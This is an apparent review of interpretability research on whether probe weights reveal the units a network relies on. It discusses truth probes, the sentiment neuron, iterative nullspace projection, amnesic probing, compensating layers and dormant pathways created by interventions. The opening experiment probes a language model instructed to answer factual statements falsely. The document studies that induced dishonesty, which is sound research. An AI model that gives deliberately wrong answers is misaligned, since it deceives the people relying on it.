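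The model had to answer "True" or "False" to factual statements, under an instruction to answer wrongly. If w is the list of the probe's weights, d_i the direction of feature i and f_i the feature's activation, the probe's output is approximately

Σ_i f_i (w·d_i)

The size of w·d_i therefore corresponds to a unit's absolute weight, and f_i (w·d_i) to its contribution. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of w·d_i. They also ranked them using the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which estimates how sensitive the answer is to each feature.

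The two rankings shared two of their top 16 features, 12 of their top 100 and 22 of their top 200. Two unrelated rankings would share fewer than one of their top 100 on average, so the probe's weights carry some information about the model, but the rank correlation was only 0.10.

Removing features from the running model confirmed the difference. Removing the shared features, those near the top of both rankings, flipped up to 27 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for probe-only features. Some advantage is expected, because the shared features' high gradient ranking already indicated that they were likely to affect the answer. When the team made the rankings on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. The gradient alone was not enough either, since removing its top 16 features flipped only 5.4 per cent of answers.

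The most useful comparison for anyone reading a map is between weights and contributions. Tiwari and colleagues fitted a sparse selection of features whose contributions reproduce the probe's output, and removed 16 of them. This flipped 17.6 per cent of answers, whereas removing the 16 features with the largest weights flipped 6.1 per cent. The two sets shared only three features. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent, only slightly more than removing the 16 features chosen using their activations.

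The features with the largest weights made up 13.9 per cent of the length of the activation vector, but removing them flipped half as many answers as removing 16 shared features that made up 5.7 per cent. Their weaker effect was therefore not due to removing too little. A large weight on a feature that is seldom active contributes little to the probe's output, and ranking by weight alone does not account for this. The result is a good reason to score units by their contributions, though it comes from one layer of one model on one task.

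Changing a model's answers is also different from changing its honesty. In a test with 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". The share of factually correct answers fell from 40 to 33 per cent. These features pushed the model towards saying "True", regardless of the facts.

Removing more features can even reduce the effect. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the shared features, the proportion of answers that flipped rose to 31 per cent at 96 features, then fell to 10 per cent at all 126. The lowest-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction from the others. The team would have badly underestimated the effect of the first 96 if they had tested only the full list.

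Tiwari and colleagues excluded another truth probe, an ordinary logistic regression, from the main experiments because its top features depended on the strength of the penalty. Its training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 per cent at every penalty strength, but at the strongest, only about four of its 30 highest-weighted features were also in the top 30 from an unpenalised fit. The probed model was the same in both cases, so at most one of these lists could be a good guide to the features it uses most.

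### The sentiment neuron, with and without

The sentiment neuron, which Radford and colleagues found through a classifier on frozen activations, is the best-known case in favour of using a head's weights to identify important units. When they fixed the neuron's value while the original model generated reviews, the sentiment of the reviews changed to match, as the classifier suggested it would. However, the evidence consists of sample reviews, with no count of how often the method worked and no comparison with fixing other units.

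Radford and colleagues also inferred that this one unit holds almost all of the model's information about sentiment, because adding the other 4,095 units improved accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points. Donnelly and Roegiest (*On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, 2019) tested this by deleting the unit and refitting the classifier. The table gives the percentage accuracy on four sets of reviews.

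| Reviews | All units | Sentiment neuron deleted | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| Customer reviews | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Deleting the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and accuracy on the Stanford reviews rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also fitted 1,000 classifiers to random sets of 100 units, and most were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone. When they removed units in order of weight, starting with the largest, a classifier using only the last 100 or so was still about as accurate as the sentiment neuron alone. The units with the smallest weights in the original classifier therefore held a good deal of information about sentiment.

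So the claim that nearly all the information is in one unit is wrong. But these tests concern the classifier, and they don't contradict the experiment with generated reviews. A classifier that loses its best unit can be refitted to use others. Changing one unit while the language model is generating text may still alter the text, even if many other units carry the same signal, because the model's later computations can't be refitted in the middle of a sentence. Neither team removed the unit during generation and measured the change in sentiment, which would show how much the model depends on it.

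Donnelly and Roegiest also trained their own copy of the language model, and it developed a sentiment neuron too, but with the opposite sign. This makes it less likely that the original unit was an accident of one training run, and it shows that the sign of such a unit means nothing outside its own network.

Later work on transformers looked for a direction instead of a neuron. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) gave Pythia-2.8b a film review followed by the words "Review Sentiment:" for it to complete. The study found the direction by intervening on the model, so it did not depend on a probe's weights. Removing the direction from every token at every layer reduced the gap between the logits for the right and wrong answers by 71 per cent. Accuracy fell to 62 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

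Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 per cent, nearly half the effect of removing it everywhere. The model apparently stored a summary of the sentiment so far at the commas. This is strong evidence that the model uses a sentiment direction, but it doesn't show that a retrained head would find the same one. It also shows that position matters, and a head fitted only to the last token wouldn't reveal how much of the effect passes through the commas.

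### A case where the information is needed

Probe weights should be a better guide to what the network uses when it can't do its job without the information. In a master's thesis, *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics*, Conan (2025) studied a network of this kind, which helps to estimate the average effect of a medical treatment. The network predicts a patient's outcome and the probability that the patient received the treatment, and a statistical procedure combines the two predictions to produce that estimate.

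The data were artificial and included a strong confounder, a factor that influences both who gets the treatment and how well they do. A network that ignored it would tend to give a wrong estimate of the treatment's effect. Conan fitted linear probes to predict the confounder from each of the network's nine shared layers. The probes explained 95 per cent of the confounder's variance at the first layer, and this share fell steadily to 69 per cent at the last.

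Conan then ranked the neurons in each layer by the size of their probe weights, set some of them to zero in the original network and recomputed the treatment effect. Zeroing the top 10 per cent consistently changed the estimate more than zeroing the bottom 10 per cent or a random 10 per cent. The effect of zeroing was concentrated in the top neurons in later layers, where fewer neurons had most of the total weight, and was spread more evenly over the ranking in early layers.

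This is the result one would hope for from an importance map, because the weights came from a new head and the effect appeared in the original network. With the H-Neurons, by contrast, a head's weights identified good detectors, but suppressing them did little to reduce false answers. The confounder was a favourable choice, though, because the training data strongly rewarded its use. Few researchers who fit a head to a large pretrained model know in advance that the model depends on the information they are looking for.

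### Large weights inside image classifiers

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether large weights matter in three trained image classifiers. They ranked the classifiers' existing weights by size instead of fitting a new head. They use "neuron" to mean a single connection, which has one weight. A unit has many connections, so removing one connection is a much smaller change than switching off the whole unit.

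Chen and colleagues compared this ranking with another, based on how much accuracy changed when they set each weight to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by about 25 per cent at most, compared with 10 per cent for unrelated rankings. But as they acknowledge, the second ranking is mostly noise, because removing one connection from a large network barely changes its accuracy. The true overlap could therefore be higher.

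The large weights mattered as a group. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, adding the same amount to every weight in the top tenth lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points, compared with six for a random tenth. When researchers removed weights and retrained the rest of the network, most of the lasting damage came from losing a narrow band around the top 0.1 per cent. The network could recover from losing most of the other large weights.

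A retrained head's weights are also single connections, so the result is a reason not to assume that larger weights matter more. The experiment didn't directly test an importance map, because the team used only the original network's weights and measured their effect on overall accuracy, not on each class.

### One class at a time

For image classifiers, one can also measure each unit's effect on each class directly by setting its channel to zero in the running network, classifying a set of labelled photographs again and recording how far the accuracy falls for each class. Repeating this for every channel gives a table of units by classes. The table has the same layout as an importance map made from a head's weights, but its entries measure effects in the original network.

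Removing a unit can greatly reduce a network's accuracy on one class while barely changing its overall accuracy. If a network has 1,000 equally common classes and removing one unit lowers its accuracy on trout from 80 to 40 per cent, overall accuracy falls by only 0.04 percentage points, provided nothing else changes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured the damage class by class and found that a small number of units accounted for much of the accuracy on particular classes. The paper responded to an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class does no more damage to overall performance than removing other units, which seemed to suggest that such units are unimportant.

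*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) combined this kind of measurement with descriptions of what each unit responds to. It concluded that a scene classifier recognizes each scene through visual concepts that are important to that scene. The lists of top units from class activation mapping, such as sofas and fireplaces for "living room", suggested something similar, but they came from the head's weights alone. The 2020 paper tested whether a unit matters to a class by changing the unit in the network.

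*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of a general-purpose audio model, selected neurons that seemed specific to a class and set them to zero. On recordings of emotional speech, this lowered accuracy for anger and happiness and changed the other emotions only slightly. On music, it improved accuracy for country and pop. According to the paper, the model had relied too heavily on these neurons, which had caused it to misclassify some recordings. In both cases, zeroing the selected neurons had more effect than zeroing random ones, so they did matter to the model, but they did not always help it recognise their own class.

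These studies did not choose their units by the weights of a retrained head, so they do not show how well such a head would have predicted the damage. A simple test would be to fit a new head to the frozen channels, score every channel for every class by its excess contribution, and check whether the channels that score highest for trout are also the ones whose removal most harms the recognition of trout. Measuring the damage for every channel in the last layer of ResNet-50 would take 2,048 runs through the test photographs, one per channel, but the frozen layers below it would have to process each photograph only once.

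## Can switching units off settle whether they matter?

Ablating a unit tests whether the network can still give the same output without the unit's normal activation, which is a narrower question than whether the unit matters. The result depends on the replacement value and on how the rest of the network responds.

### What to put in a unit's place

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a data set, and resample ablation copies the unit's activation from another input chosen at random. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on every fish photograph and 3 on every other photograph, half the photographs show fish, and each step of one in the activation adds one to the fish logit. On a fish photograph, the methods have these effects:

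| Replacement | New activation | Change in fish logit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 |
| Mean | 4 | −1 |
| Resampled from another fish | 5 | 0 |
| Resampled from something else | 3 | −2 |

The unit makes a difference of 2 between fish and other things. Zero ablation has a much larger effect because it pushes the activation lower than it ever goes on a real photograph.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They pair each input with a partner from the opposite class. If m is the midpoint between the unit's two activations and Δ is the partner's activation minus the original one, then replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

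λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the unit as it was, 0 puts it halfway between the classes, and −1 gives it the partner's activation. In the fish example, zero ablation is a dose of −4. If the activations were 5 and 4.8, the dose would be −49. Researchers who use a standard method therefore apply a different dose to each pair of inputs, usually without knowing it.

One can also ablate a direction, such as a head's list of weights for trout. If ŵ is that list rescaled to length one, the new activations are

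h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

For example, removing the direction (1, 1)/√2 from the activations (3, 1) leaves (1, −1), so both units change. Ablating a subspace removes several directions at once.

### Two units that do the same job

Suppose units a and b are both 1 on fish and 0 on everything else, and the later layers compute a fish score of min(1, a + b). A network can build this function as a + b − max(0, a + b − 1). On a fish photograph, the score is:

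| Units set to zero | Fish score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| a | 1 |
| b | 1 |
| a and b | 0 |

Removing either unit alone has no effect, so someone who ablates one unit at a time may conclude that the network uses neither, although removing both destroys the output. A related problem arises when the score is a + b and the network answers "fish" whenever the score is above 0.5. Removing one unit then halves the score but changes no answers. Measuring the score would reveal the effect in that case, but not in the case shown in the table.

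Testing every pair of units is seldom practical, since 2,048 units form about 2.1 million pairs. It could also miss a signal that has more than two copies. An alternative is to remove the information from the whole layer.

### Deleting a direction can leave the information behind

A common test is to fit a probe, delete its direction from the running network and measure the fall in accuracy. Jiang checked whether the deletion works by fitting a new probe to the altered activations. The models were mostly small, with four layers, and their tasks included tracking bracket nesting depth and whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. In a transformer's first layer, the bracket probe's accuracy was 1.000 before the deletion, and a refitted probe also reached 1.000 after it. In the last layer of a Mamba model trained on the odd-or-even task, the figures were 0.987 and 0.988. Refitted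 probes still succeeded when Jiang deleted the original probe's directions for every class.

Jiang explains this with an example in which a layer stores a label y twice, so its activations are h = (y, y). If the probe uses only the first coordinate, deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the label from the second coordinate. The network's accuracy collapses if its later layers use the first coordinate and stays the same if they use the second. The label is available in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs the label.

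On the bracket task, deleting the direction reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third, even though a refitted probe did as well as before. Deleting random directions with similar variance had almost no effect, so the damage was specific to the probe's direction. This shows that the models are sensitive to that direction, but not that they need the information to do the task.

### Iterative nullspace projection

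*Null It Out*, the 2020 paper that introduced iterative nullspace projection, starts from the same observation: after one deletion, a new classifier can often still recover the property from other directions. The method therefore repeats the deletion:

1. Fit a linear probe that predicts the property from the layer's activations.
2. Remove the part of the activations that lies along the probe's weights. What remains lies in the probe's nullspace, where its weighted sum is always zero.
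3. Fit a new probe to what remains and remove its direction too.
4. Continue until a new probe does no better than chance.
5. Apply all the removals inside the running network and measure its accuracy.

The refit check in step 3 shows whether the removal has worked. But each round removes at least one dimension from the activations, along with any other information encoded there. Step 5 should therefore compare the result with that of removing the same number of random directions.

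Jiang applied this to the pretrained models Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M after fine-tuning them on the tasks. The limit was 256 directions out of 768. In the table, a loss of 1 means accuracy fell to chance.

| Task and model | Refitted probe's accuracy | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, Pythia | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Odd or even, Mamba | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
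| Brackets, Pythia | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Brackets, Mamba | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

On the odd-or-even task, deleting a single direction had done little damage to either model. The larger removal eliminated most of their accuracy, while random removals of the same size lowered it by less than 0.03. The small effect of deleting one direction therefore didn't show that the models could do without the information. The bracket results are less clear because removing random directions also did damage, especially in Pythia.

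These results have limits. Only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs reached chance before the limit of 256 directions, and the losses varied a lot between runs. The models are small and the tasks are formal exercises. A network might also keep the information in a nonlinear form that no linear probe detects. The property that Jiang removed was the answer the models had been trained to give. On the odd-or-even task, Jiang removed it in the last few layers, where it would be surprising if a model didn't need it. Removing an intermediate property, such as the presence of fingers in a fish photograph, would show more about how a network reaches its answer.

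One run of a four-layer Mamba model on the odd-or-even task was an exception. Removing 23 directions lowered a refitted probe's score to 0.514, close to the chance level of 0.5, but the model lost no accuracy.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, had already used iterative nullspace projection to test whether a language model uses the information that probes can find in it. They removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. It was right about 94 per cent of the time before any removal, because the word was in its input.

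| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

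Probes detected the start and end of phrases with accuracy well above the 59 per cent that comes from always giving the most common answer, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removing the property. This is good evidence that at least the last step of the network can leave decodable information unused. When the word was hidden from BERT, however, removing phrase-boundary information from some middle layers did reduce its accuracy.

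Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained the part that predicts words. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property can account for the damage. Word accuracy returned to at least 92 per cent for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74 per cent. Removing 738 directions from the 768-dimensional activations had evidently destroyed much more than information about grammatical relations.

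In a later replication, the random control gave a worse result. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared iterative projection with two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean activations and the mean of all the others. LEACE, a related method, is mathematically guaranteed to remove all linear information about the property. The table shows BERT's word accuracy in per cent, with the result of removing an equal number of random directions in brackets.

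| Method | Grammatical relation | Detailed part of speech | Broad part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

For two of the three properties, iterative projection did less damage than random projections, so those results can't show that BERT used the property. The other methods give clearer evidence that it did, but their effects are much smaller. Removing the detailed part of speech caused a drop of about 80 percentage points with iterative projection and 29 with mean projection, so most of the larger drop came from damage to other information.

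Mean projection needs few directions because it removes the activation pattern instead of the weights. In the earlier Gaussian example, the best weights were proportional to (1, 2), although only unit 1 varied with the class. Deleting the weight direction leaves the combination 2x₁ − x₂, and a new classifier using it is wrong only 9.9 per cent of the time. Deleting the difference in means, (1, 0), leaves only unit 2, which carries no information about the class. More generally, if the classes have the same mean activations, no linear head can have lower cross-entropy than one that ignores the activations. The loss is convex, so replacing every example with its class mean can't raise a head's average loss. If the class means are equal, the head then gives every example the same prediction.

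*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, a 2022 paper on mean projection, found that a single projection removed gender information from word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection, and disturbed the relations between other words less.

### Later layers may compensate

An ablation can also make a unit look less important than its direct contribution would suggest, because later layers can compensate for the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, and layer 20 then contributed more to the original answer. Some later feed-forward layers, which had been lowering the answer's score, also lowered it less. This happened even though the model's training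 had never involved switching parts off at random, which might have taught it to compensate.

Compensation doesn't require the network to detect damage. Suppose unit c adds 4 to the right answer's logit, and a later unit always subtracts half of what c adds, for a net effect of 2. Setting c to zero removes its direct contribution of 4, but the later unit then stops subtracting 2, so the logit falls by only 2. The later unit appears to respond to the damage, but it follows the same rule whether or not c is switched off.

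Ahmad and colleagues found evidence of such counterweights in four language models that judged statements true or false. One or two neurons per model carried just over half of the signal for the verdict. The team changed those neurons by different doses and measured how much later units contributed. Within the normal range of activations, the contribution was roughly

E(λ) = own + γλ

with a fixed slope γ for each later unit. A counterweight has a negative slope. Of 81 later units and directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. A straight line suggests a standing response rather than a backup that switches on after damage. But the team tested mainly this one task and selected units whose output weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

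In the example, unit c directly adds 4 to the logit, but its total effect, meaning how much the final logit depends on c, is 2. An ablation measures the total effect, so a small result does not imply a small direct contribution.

Later layers can also recover information that was removed from an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed broad part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. A small effect on word prediction would therefore not show that BERT could predict words without the information.

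### Activations that never occur naturally

The opposite risk is that an ablation damages the network, or produces the expected answer, by creating activations that never occur on real inputs. Realistic replacement values don't prevent this. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two units whose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside it. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the units.

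Such a departure is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether these cases can be told apart. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts, so the researchers knew which interventions depended on them.

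Measuring how far the altered activations were from natural ones didn't help identify which interventions succeeded by relying on a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures had AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. A better test was to hold later neurons within their natural ranges and see whether the intervention still succeeded. This test failed more often when the pathway kept every neuron within its range and only the combination was unusual.

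In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did on one grammatical task, but only when the search had to avoid the directions that normally carried the signal. So the problem may be uncommon in ordinary experiments, although the test could have missed unusual combinations of neuron values.

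### The dispute over dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how an intervention can create a pathway instead of finding one. Its example is a network with one input x and three hidden units. The units' activations are (x, 0, x) and their output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output, x, comes entirely from unit 3. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero.

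If we now run the network on x = 1 and replace the part of its activations along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the corresponding part from x = 5, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the variation in unit 1 has switched on unit 2, while unit 3 has not changed. The result wrongly suggests that this direction carries the input to the output.

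Makelov and colleagues report a similar case in GPT-2. The model was given sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just before naming the person John gives something to. It had to supply the missing name, "Mary". The team trained a direction in a feed-forward layer to make the model favour the wrong name. Replacing activations along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent, whereas replacing all of the layer's hidden activations increased it by 8 per cent. When the team kept only the part of the direction that could affect the layer's output, the reduction was 13.5 per cent. They regard this as evidence that the intervention relied on a dormant pathway.

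Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test can also reject a direction that the network uses. In the three-unit network, unit 3's own direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Intervening with only that part changes the output from 1 to 1.8, while the full direction changes it to 5, so only 20 per cent of the effect remains. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the intervention changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the change in preference is a better measure, because several components may share one signal.

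The 20 per cent figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. When rescaled to length one, that direction changes the output to 5. But the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because only one line in this network's activations can affect its output. The objection therefore holds for the toy network, where the test can't separate the two directions either way, but it doesn't explain why the GPT-2 direction had a much larger effect than the whole layer.

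Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examine that kind of discrepancy more generally. They prove that if one divides a layer's activations into perpendicular parts, the effects of replacing each part approximately add up to the effect of replacing the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. Training a direction to have the largest possible effect favours such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole, most of the excess disappeared.

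Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these pathways as real facts about the network. That is reasonable when studying what the network could do, but an effect that appears only under intervention doesn't show what the network relies on for its normal predictions. A retrained head is less exposed to this problem than a direction trained on the effects of intervening on it, because the head is fitted using only activations and labels, but the intervention used to test the head still needs checking.

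### What a large effect or no effect can show

Suppose setting a unit to its mean lowers a network's accuracy on trout from 80 to 60 per cent. If doing the same to random units with similar variance lowers accuracy much less, and replacing the unit's activation with resampled values gives a similar result to using the mean, then the network's recognition of these trout photographs depends on that activation. Showing that the effect is specific to trout requires testing other classes. Even then, the unit might help by cancelling noise and carry no information about trout itself. Intervening on a direction or subspace can also create an effect that the network doesn't normally produce, which a comparison with replacing the whole layer's activations can reveal.

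If accuracy stays at 80 per cent, the network can recognise these photographs without the unit's normal activation. Showing that it doesn't need the information would also require removing the unit's close correlates, showing that a refitted probe falls to chance, and checking that later layers don't recover what was removed. Even then, the conclusion would cover only linear information. Running the same experiment on something known to matter at that layer helps confirm that the test can detect an effect. The number of photographs also matters, because with only 50 of trout, a fall from 80 to 78 per cent is a difference of one photograph.
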